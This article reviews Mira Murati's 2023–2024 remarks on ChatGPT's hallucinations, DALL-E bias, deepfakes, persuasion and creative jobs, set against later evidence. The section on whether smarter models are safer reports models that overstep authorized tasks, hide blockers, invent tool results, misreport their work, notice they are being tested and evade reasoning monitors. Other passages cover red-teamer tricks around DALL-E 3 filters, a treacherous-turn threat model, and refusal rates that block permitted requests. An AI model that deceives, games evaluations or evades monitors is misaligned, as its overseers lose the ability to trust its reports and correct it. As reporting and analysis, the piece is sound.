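# Mira Murati on the errors, misuse and social effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2023–2024

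## Murati's role at OpenAI and the errors she said ChatGPT makes

Mira Murati is an Albanian-born engineer who was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, when those products first became widely used. In interviews and talks in 2023 and 2024, she said that ChatGPT makes up facts, that image models pick up biases from their training data, that people can use the technology to do harm, and that some jobs will disappear. She also said that companies like OpenAI should not decide alone what values AI has and how people use it.

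Murati studied engineering at Dartmouth College and worked at Tesla before joining OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, in 2018. As chief technology officer, she led its research, product and safety teams. She served as interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman from the post. Brice (2024) writes in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* that Murati had reportedly raised concerns with the board about "a race to the bottom on safety", but eventually supported Altman's return. She resigned on 25 September 2024 and now heads Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company she co-founded.

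ChatGPT runs on large language models such as GPT-4, which are neural networks that OpenAI trains in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a great deal of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. In SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview from April 2023, Murati described this later stage as amplifying good behaviour and "de-amplifying" bad.

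OpenAI practises iterative deployment, which means it releases a system to gradually larger groups and corrects it based on how they use it. This is in addition to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output before release. Murati told the AP that a system needs "contact with reality" because a laboratory cannot find all its weak points. She gave ChatGPT as an example of iterative deployment. Business customers had used the underlying technology for months before OpenAI adapted it to dialogue and tried it on a small trusted group. OpenAI then opened it to everyone on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", mostly to collect feedback.

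### Invented facts

The fault Murati named most often, and the one users met first, was hallucination, in which a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact. In TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023), the interviewer asked her a question that ChatGPT had suggested about its own limitations. Murati answered that ChatGPT is a big neural net trained to predict the next word and that, like all such models, "it may make up facts". She called the confident tone of these statements "a core challenge" and offered dialogue as a partial remedy, since a user who doubts an answer can ask "Are you sure?" and give the model a chance to revise it.

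Four months later, in *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT*, an episode of *The Circuit*, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang pressed her on the same point, asking why ChatGPT does not sometimes say "I don't know". *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025), a later transcript of the June 2023 programme, records Murati's reply a little roughly. She distinguished the aim of predicting words from the aim of being reliable, and added that some of the training text is biased and some of it wrong. Hallucination was among the things that worried her most, and she said users "cannot fully blindly rely" on the output. When Chang objected that "hallucination" is a very human word for a machine's mistakes, Murati said that people also rarely admit ignorance in conversation and make up answers, sometimes without meaning to.

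OpenAI published a much fuller explanation of these errors in September 2025, a year after Murati left. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two sources, the first of which is the one Murati gave. In pretraining, a model sees only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking sentences as true or false. It can still learn whatever follows a pattern, such as spelling and closing brackets, so large models hardly ever get these wrong. A stranger's date of birth follows no pattern. If the training text mentions it once or never, the model has nothing to infer it from, yet a date is plainly the sort of thing that should come next. A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares this to sorting pet photographs by the pet's birthday, a task at which any algorithm would fail, however advanced. It would fail even if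 every label were correct. Murati was right that some training text is false, but a model would invent facts even if all of it were true.

Her account omits the second source. After pretraining, developers judge their models by tests, and most tests count only right answers. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and silence earns nothing, then guessing earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than silence only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). On most leaderboards *c* is zero, so a model scores higher on average by always guessing, even when it guesses someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If *c* were one, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* was above 50%, and if *c* were three, only when *p* was above 75%.

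OpenAI illustrates the effect with the results of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Right, of those attempted | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | −51 |

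A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini two points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gives almost three times as many false answers. This comparison supports Murati on why false statements arise but counts against her on why they persist. Her reply to Chang made "I don't know" sound like an answer the technology could hardly be expected to give, yet gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions and gave almost as many right answers as o4-mini. Her comparison with people holds up better than one might expect, since Kalai and colleagues open with a similar comparison to students who bluff in a hard exam. But students bluff because the marking rewards it, which examiners can change.

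Talking back to ChatGPT works best as a remedy for users who already have some reason to doubt its answer. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all false. A user who got all three would know that something was wrong but still wouldn't know the real title. Murati also showed Chang a stronger remedy, a browsing plug-in that let ChatGPT look up its claims on the web. The plug-in helps as long as the lookup works and ChatGPT reports any lookup that fails.

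People outside the company disagreed in 2023 about whether hallucinations could be fixed. "This isn't fixable," the linguist Emily Bender told the AP (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). In her view, a language model always makes things up and is right only by chance. She thought tuning could raise the share of correct answers, but the remaining errors would be in obscure matters, where readers are least likely to notice them. Altman, visiting India that June, expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and people to have stopped talking about it by then.

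*AA-Omniscience*, a 2026 leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than declining to answer. (The same calculation on SimpleQA, which has different questions, gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.) OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, up from 50% for its predecessor, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%. These figures come from *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园).

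Such a wide gap between two leading models released in the same season is hard to reconcile with "not fixable", at least if fixing means getting a model to decline to answer when it lacks the information. It suggests that much depends on what each company trains for. Artificial Analysis also finds that the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, does not have the lowest hallucination rate, so answering more questions correctly and declining to answer the others are to some extent separate abilities. Bender's guess about where the errors would occur has held up better. Kalai and colleagues also expect models to make errors on rare facts that follow no pattern.

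### The women in DALL-E's training images

Bias is a systematic skew in what a model produces, for instance in how it depicts women or treats political views. Murati gave the AP an example from DALL-E of how correcting one bias can introduce another. She said OpenAI had seen harmful bias in the images, so it adjusted the ratio of female to male pictures in the training data. That led to "a different bias" because many of the added pictures were sexual, and the team had to adjust again. She concluded that developers must audit constantly and check each intervention for unintended effects.

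OpenAI had already described similar work in 2022, but with the events in a different order. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company first filtered violent and sexual images out of a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the filter to catch nearly all objectionable images, even though this also removed many harmless ones. It then compared models trained on the full and filtered collections. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full collection drew more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered collection drew almost only men.

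To find out why, the team counted words in the captions. The filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original collection may show women in sexualized contexts more often and that the filter itself may be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on the next version of the generator, gives the same two explanations.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the surviving pictures more weight in training. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures are cats. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. At full scale nobody can list every category that needs this treatment, so OpenAI trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. A picture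 with a probability of 0.8 is four times as likely to come from the unfiltered collection, so it gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The team deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made less common. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about one percentage point of their levels before filtering.

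So in the written account, OpenAI removed sexual images first, which caused the shortage of women, and then rebalanced the data. Murati has the rebalancing first and the sexual images as its unwelcome result. She may have been compressing the story for an interview or describing another round of the work; it is unclear from the two accounts which. The order affects what the rebalancing appears to have fixed. Murati presents the change of ratio as a measure against harmful bias in general. The 2022 reweighting aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model already tended to show chief executives as men, and OpenAI set that older skew aside as a difficult problem it was still studying.

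Her point holds in either order. A filter that nobody designed with gender in mind changed how often women appeared, and the team found out only because it checked afterward.

### Whether smarter models are safer

Her most hopeful claim was that the technology's progress would itself make it easier to control. In 2023 she told the AP, cautiously, that a model that cannot understand an ambiguous or high-level instruction is hard to align with what people want, but that if it does understand, "you can figure out how to make it follow this direction". She went further in a June 2024 talk at Dartmouth, which Golec (2024) describes in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*. She said that capability and safety "go hand-in-hand" and that it is "much easier to direct a smarter system", since one can just tell it what not to do.

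The first version is hard to dispute, because a model has to understand an instruction to follow it, and many early chatbot failures were failures to understand. But understanding alone is not enough. In 2023 Murati still left developers work to do once the model had understood, but in 2024 she barely mentioned that work. OpenAI's own article on hallucination also contains a small counterexample, in which a little more ability makes it harder for a model to be honest about what it knows. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in the language, while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust itself.

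OpenAI's 2026 releases allow a rough test, and they don't show a steady trend. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied that model, records a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. For the *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would overstep the target it had authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI never released a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. GeekPark reports that the company dropped it at the last moment because it seriously overstepped its authority in tests and misreported its work.

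GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, at least by that measure. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, as Murati would have predicted.

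Other results got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", the failure to tell the user about an obstacle, such as a missing file, that stopped part of the work. GeekPark reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hid such obstacles in 22.28% of cases, against 11.09% for its predecessor. With a broken search tool, it made up results 23.00% of the time, against 7.58%. Murati had shown browsing on television as a remedy for errors, but a tool for checking facts does more harm than good if the model invents what the tool returned.

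The model also became less resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get past its refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute needed half as many queries as before to break the cybersecurity safeguards of a pre-release version. OpenAI tightened the model's refusals in response, and the share of legitimate security tasks it would carry out fell from 90.7% to 78.1%. This fits Murati's warning about DALL-E that each intervention disturbs something else.

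None of this refutes her outright. Successive models differ in safety training as well as ability, so a worse score could come from a hurried release and a better one from extra work. One finding favours the stronger version of her claim. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the hidden obstacles, so telling the model what not to do did help in this case. Instructions do not always help, though. The developer Theo Browne, whose complaints GeekPark relays, begged GPT-6.2 Astra in its standing instructions to explain itself in the simplest words, and got the same jargon as before.

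A harder problem for her argument is that greater ability may also make the tests less reliable. GeekPark reports that in 85% of test runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's written reasoning included the suspicion that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read this reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve and interprets level scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise, including when the score supports Murati's argument.

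## Her warnings about misuse, from deepfakes to persuasion

OpenAI also had to prepare for people using its AI systems to do harm. The most pressing worry in 2024 was the elections due in the United States, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union. DALL-E 3, the video generator Sora and the voice-copying tool Voice Engine could all help someone make deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of things that did not happen.

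### How OpenAI tested DALL-E 3

In an October 2023 interview with Fortune, published as *Who is Mira Murati?* (Robison and Lev-Ram, 2023), Murati explained how OpenAI checks a model for risks. The team examines the training data before it has a prototype. It then tests the prototype internally and asks red-teamers to probe the abilities that worry the company most. If the model is very good at photorealistic faces, for instance, they look at how much harm someone could do with those faces and at harmful bias. The team then adds safeguards and audits the output after each one, to make sure it has not made the product "completely useless or really frustrating".

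Murati used faces as an example of how hard this balance is. DALL-E 3 rejected requests for faces with what OpenAI defined as sensitive characteristics, and a rule that broad also blocks people with harmless intentions. Murati accepted this drawback at first. She said OpenAI was stricter because the technology was new, and that the company would relax its rules as it learned what the model was doing.

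OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 describes several safeguards besides the rule on faces. ChatGPT could refuse a request, and classifiers and lists of blocked words could stop it. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to replace the names of public figures with general descriptions, so a request for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became one for "a political leader" doing the same. A final classifier checked the finished picture. Red-teamers had found ways around any single safeguard. They could ask for "red liquid" instead of blood, or hint at a famous person without giving a name. Asking for the grainy look of a security camera got past some refusals and made invented events more believable.

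OpenAI then measured how often pictures of public figures still got through. On 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures, an early version drew a public figure in 2.5% of its pictures and the released version drew none. A harder test used 500 prompts from an early trial with users, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures. The released version refused 62.8% of them and drew a public figure in about 0.7%. OpenAI had used the same trial to improve the safeguards, so the low rate in this test is weak evidence that they would stop tricks nobody had yet tried.

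The safeguards also altered pictures that needed no correction, a problem Murati's audits were meant to catch. OpenAI had ChatGPT add details such as ethnicity and gender to vague prompts to make the people in its pictures more varied. In a scene about tiny potato kings, ChatGPT put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of the safeguards on a later image generator, the one built into GPT-4o, using thousands of conversations in which red-teamers had tried to defeat them. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the filters on prompts and pictures, cut rule-breaking results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%. It also more than doubled wrongful refusals of permitted requests, from 5.9% to 14.4%, though ordinary users make fewer borderline requests than red-teamers do. OpenAI also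 became more permissive, as Murati had predicted. The new generator no longer blocked images of adult public figures in general, but let them opt out.

### Sora, Voice Engine and the 2024 elections

In March 2024, Murati told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI would "not be releasing anything that we don't feel confident on" when it came to elections, as Hetzner reports in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (2024). She also said that Sora would "definitely" launch by the end of the year and would refuse to depict public figures, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora will one day add audio, editing, and may allow nudity*. OpenAI met that deadline, releasing Sora on 9 December 2024, about five weeks after the US presidential election. Cost as well as caution may have delayed the release, since Murati had told the Journal that Sora was much more expensive than DALL-E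 and that OpenAI still had to bring the cost down.

That June she described the company's election work in a live podcast interview, On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024). She said OpenAI was trying to detect abuse more accurately and act on it quickly, reduce political bias and hallucinations, and direct people who asked about voting to correct information. In mentioning bias, she was answering critics, including Elon Musk, who had called ChatGPT too liberal.

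OpenAI (2024) had published its rules in January, in *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*. It banned chatbots that pretend to be candidates and applications that discourage people from voting. It also banned applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how well its tools could tailor persuasion to individuals.

Swisher pressed Murati on Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. A political consultant was facing a $6 million fine over automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice during the New Hampshire primary, and Swisher asked why OpenAI would make such a tool. She suggested that perhaps nobody should make an invention that sounds like an episode of *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology gone wrong. Murati called that approach "hopeless". She said OpenAI had built Voice Engine in 2022 and still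 limited access to it because making it safe required work with governments, creators and civil society. Earlier in the interview, she had compared AI to cities and bridges, which engineers build by managing the risk.

Her reply works better as an argument against banning the whole technology than as an answer to Swisher's question, since she named no use of voice copying that would justify the danger. OpenAI had followed some of Swisher's advice by keeping the tool from the public for two years. But one company's restraint has a limited effect, since someone had faked Biden's voice without OpenAI's tool.

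After the US election, OpenAI reported that in the month before election day, ChatGPT had rejected an estimated 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates and Joe Biden. In about a million answers, ChatGPT sent people to CanIVote.org, an official source of voting information. In about two million more, on election day and the day after, it told people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press. OpenAI also saw no evidence that covert influence operations had used its models to go viral or build lasting audiences around the election.

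Desmarais (2024), in *ChatGPT blocked 250,000 AI image requests of US election candidates*, describes the rejected requests as attempts to make deepfakes. Some must have been, but the total doesn't separate forged arrest photographs from harmless cartoons, and it excludes requests that got through. The finding on influence operations is more informative, though OpenAI can monitor only its own services. On political bias, the company reported that it had worked to stop ChatGPT from expressing political preferences or recommending candidates. That is a narrower aim than the one Murati gave Swisher, since a chatbot that endorses no candidate can still describe one party's policies more favorably.

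Independent researchers have tested how chatbots could affect votes in this period. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, that took place during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates, which changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements did. But the researchers had arranged the conversations, so the experiment does not show how many votes AI changed in 2024.

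AI-generated advertisements also appeared in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that they did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. His victory alone does little to show that the deepfakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them.

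### How provenance data works and gets lost

Refusing requests does not help with fakes that people have already made using other tools. Murati told Swisher that people therefore need robust ways to recognize deepfakes, and she named two that OpenAI had introduced for images: provenance data and a classifier.

Provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Under the common standard, C2PA, the record for a DALL-E 3 picture names the tool and lists later edits, and OpenAI adds a cryptographic signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if the record has been changed. This makes the record hard to forge, as OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explains, but it is easy to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and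 uploading, resizing or converting the file can also destroy it, so a missing record proves nothing about how a picture was made. An intact record helps viewers only if their browser or platform displays it, and few did when OpenAI contributed a case study to Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that works on AI practices.

The classifier examines the picture itself, so it still works when the record is gone. In OpenAI's internal tests, it recognized about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images not made by AI. The share of false alarms depends on how rare the fakes are. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 come from DALL-E 3 and the rest from cameras. The classifier would correctly flag about 98 and could wrongly flag about 50, so about a third of its alarms could be false. It would also miss most fakes from other companies' generators,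 since it flagged only 5–10% of those.

AI-generated text was even harder to identify. Murati told Swisher that OpenAI was looking at watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content. By August 2024, it had developed a text watermark that survived paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text with software or having another model reword it. OpenAI did not release it, partly because it was concerned that the watermark would stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

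OpenAI has since added more provenance measures. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it began putting SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, into its images in May 2026 because such a mark can survive a screenshot. It also opened a public checking tool, which gives no verdict when it finds no signal. OpenAI extended the work to audio in July, and to text in the European Union in October to comply with the EU's AI Act.

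Labels cannot settle every dispute over deepfakes. When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised a visible watermark and C2PA data on every video, user control over who could use their likeness, and measures to block public figures who had not opted in. These protections did not fully cover people who had died. Within weeks, users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, and OpenAI paused depictions of him at the estate's request. A watermark would not have resolved the complaint, because the estate objected to how the videos treated King. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

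### Whether chatbots can control what people think

When Swisher mentioned studies suggesting that online disinformation has less effect than people fear, Murati raised a different worry, that current systems are "very capable of persuasion". Later in the interview, she called the prospect of someone using them to control society "incredibly scary".

The best evidence that she was right about AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, who had chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

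| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Many then returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

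The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were true, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This makes hallucination more dangerous than it appears in tests of factual questions, because an invented fact can help win an argument about as well as a real one.

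In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

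Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found strong immediate effects in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in such experiments have agreed to take part, often for pay. Simon argues that outside a study, the hard part is getting someone's attention.

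A field experiment supports him. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

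So a chatbot can change people's minds when they sit down to argue with it, but it has few opportunities if it must wait for them to mention politics. That counts against Murati's fear of control over a whole society, at least for this kind of covert influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have carried over to the real world. But the field experiment covered only one policy, and a chatbot that raised the subject itself might have more effect. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* also reports that campaigns in the 2026 midterms have begun using AI to contact voters directly. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close vote if a widely used chatbot pushed millions of people the same way.

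### The "small chance" of catastrophe

Deepfakes and political persuasion are dangerous mainly because of the people who use them. In her Fortune interview, Murati distinguished this "normal" misuse from a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to succeed. She called both misuse, although in a treacherous turn the system itself is the danger. Nuclear weapons were the closest comparison she could find, and she wanted regulation to reduce the risk.

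Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram that utopia and disaster were both possible and that she was very optimistic. She saw "a small chance" that civilization would end, though she gave no number, and thought that was enough to make the risk worth considering. Her reasoning holds for a wide range of probabilities, because a loss that large justifies considerable effort even if it is unlikely.

Refusals and watermarks would do little against a treacherous turn because they restrict what users do, and red-teaming could miss one if the system recognized that it was being tested. Murati pointed instead to Superalignment, an OpenAI team with a large share of computing power whose task was to keep AI systems in line with human values.

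By the time she spoke to Swisher eight months later, OpenAI had disbanded that team. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had left and written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Murati told Swisher that she disagreed, and that the team was only one of several working on safety.

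## The 2024 remark on creative jobs and the evidence on who lost work

Murati predicted that AI would make people more creative but might also eliminate some creative jobs. She was speaking at Dartmouth's engineering school on 8 June 2024, in a conversation with Jeffrey Blackburn, a trustee of the college. When they discussed whether OpenAI's tools could write scripts and make films, Murati said the tools could do so in collaboration with people. "Some creative jobs maybe will go away," she added, but maybe they "shouldn't have been there in the first place" if the content they produce "is not very high quality".

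NBC Connecticut, which carried a CNBC report of the talk, printed Murati's whole sentence. PetaPixel's *OpenAI CTO* (2024) and Lake's *AI could kill creative jobs* (2024) left out the condition about quality. Two years later, TechRadar's *Some creative jobs maybe will go away* quoted her in full but left the condition out of its headline. Murati seems to dismiss creative jobs in general when the condition is missing, but her full sentence makes the narrower claim that AI may remove work that was poor to begin with.

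Murati had been predicting job losses for a year. In the 2023 episode of *The Circuit*, she told Chang that AI would definitely eliminate some jobs and change others, according to *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT*. She gave prompt engineering, or wording requests to a model, as an example of a new job nobody had foreseen. That July she described DALL-E to WIRED as a tool that enhances creativity. Golec reports that when Blackburn asked at Dartmouth which industries AI would affect most, Murati answered "Everything".

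In the same talk she said that "we don't really understand the impact" AI will have on jobs. She said she was no economist, but she thought "strictly repetitive" jobs were most at risk. Her two descriptions of the jobs at risk are not equivalent, because someone who translates instruction manuals may do much the same thing every day and do it very well.

### The objections and her follow-up post

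The photographer Boris Eldagsen objected that low-quality work still pays the rent. An illustrator may live on mediocre commissions and use the income to make better pictures. A dull advertisement gives the client a reason to want a better one, but that doesn't mean the job of making it shouldn't have existed. Will Elliott, in *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a column for Dartmouth's student newspaper, quoted Murati's condition about quality and similarly accused her of confusing how well people do a job with whether the job should exist.

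Elliott's main complaint was that OpenAI's models had learned from hundreds of millions of images and lines of text made by people, many of them in the creative jobs Murati was discussing. He compared her to someone who claims they would be better off if their parents had never been born.

The technology writer Ed Zitron argued that firms will accept mediocre output to save money. If he is right, doing good work won't protect people's jobs, because clients only need the machine's version to be good enough for the price. PetaPixel gives an example from the same month, when the chief executive of Klarna, a payments company, boasted that generative AI would save it $10 million that year at the expense of photographers and the photo industry. The figure shows how strong the incentive is, but it doesn't measure the quality of Klarna's new pictures.

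Murati returned to the subject in a post on X on 22 June. 80 Level's *AI is Going to Kill "Some Creative Jobs", According to OpenAI's CTO* quotes her comparison of AI to spreadsheets, which "changed things for accountants and bookkeepers". She said AI could likewise write online ads or make "generic images and templates". She distinguished "temporary creative tasks" from work that adds "lasting meaning and value to society", and said AI would take over the repetitive parts of creative work and leave artists more time for the important ones.

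This partly answers Elliott's first criticism, because Murati now wrote about tasks, and an illustrator can lose a task and keep the job. It does not answer Eldagsen, because many illustrators and copywriters are paid to make online ads and generic images, and time freed for better work helps them only if someone buys that work. Nor does it answer Zitron, since it assumes that clients will keep paying people for high-level work when a cheap substitute is available. The spreadsheet comparison does not answer Elliott's main complaint at all, because spreadsheets were not trained on the ledgers of the bookkeepers they would replace.

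### Sora's training data and the promise to pay creators

Murati had already struggled with questions about training data in March 2024, when Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked her what OpenAI had used to train Sora. She answered that it was "publicly available data and licensed data", according to the transcript in *OpenAI's Mira Murati says she is "not sure"*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World. When Stern asked whether that included YouTube videos, Murati said, "I'm actually not sure about that." She said videos from Facebook and Instagram might be included if they were publicly available, but she was not confident. She declined to discuss the stock-picture company Shutterstock, but confirmed after the interview that the licensed data included its content.

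In the On with Kara Swisher interview in June, Swisher suggested that a chief technology officer ought to know where the training data came from, and Murati conceded that she had handled the question badly. She still would not name the sources, but now gave a different reason, calling them a trade secret that helped OpenAI stay competitive. It is unclear whether in March she did not know or did not want to say. She did list broad categories: public data, data OpenAI pays for, and data from users who allow its use. A video can be publicly available even if the person who made it never agreed to its use in training.

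Murati acknowledged that she had no answer on how to pay people for work that contributes to AI models. She told Chang in 2023 that she did not know how to account for information created by everyone on the internet. That October she mentioned revenue sharing to Robison and Lev-Ram, but added "we don't have a solution" and wondered how to measure what a person's work contributes.

It is hard to measure how much one person's work contributed to a model, because training on each example slightly adjusts the same internal numbers and there is no record of what the model learned from each one. In principle, a developer could retrain the model without one illustrator's pictures and compare the results. But training a large model is very expensive, and removing one person's work would usually change almost nothing, even though the model could not exist without such work in bulk. A scheme that paid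 people by measured effect would therefore pay nearly everyone very little.

Licensing avoids this problem because the two sides agree on a price. By June 2024, OpenAI had deals with News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media, and Swisher pointed out that record companies had long managed to pay for content. Murati said OpenAI negotiated with each partner individually. Individual negotiation suits a large publisher with an archive and lawyers much better than a freelance illustrator.

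At Dartmouth, the AI researcher Joy Buolamwini asked Murati about creators whose work trains AI without their consent. Murati replied that OpenAI gives people "a lot of control" over how its products use their data, that users can have their data removed from training, and that the company was experimenting with ways to compensate contributors. These controls help users who don't want OpenAI to train on their chats, but they are much less useful to artists who have never used ChatGPT and whose work is widely available online.

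On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and keep them out of training. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that OpenAI planned to release the tool by 2025 and that the opt-out would apply to future training. One musician immediately objected that this ignored what the company had already scraped. Murati told Swisher in June that OpenAI was building the tool.

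OpenAI missed the deadline. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) found that the company had stopped mentioning Media Manager and had last given an update in August. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority." The composer and campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thought the design was unfair in any case because it put the burden on creators, most of whom "will never even hear about it". Murati had left OpenAI before the deadline, but Media Manager was the most concrete thing she had offered creators.

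### Whether skilled freelancers kept their work

Economists had an early chance to see whose work AI replaced on freelance marketplaces, where contracts are short. A client there who prefers ChatGPT can stop hiring at once, whereas an employer may take years to change its staff.

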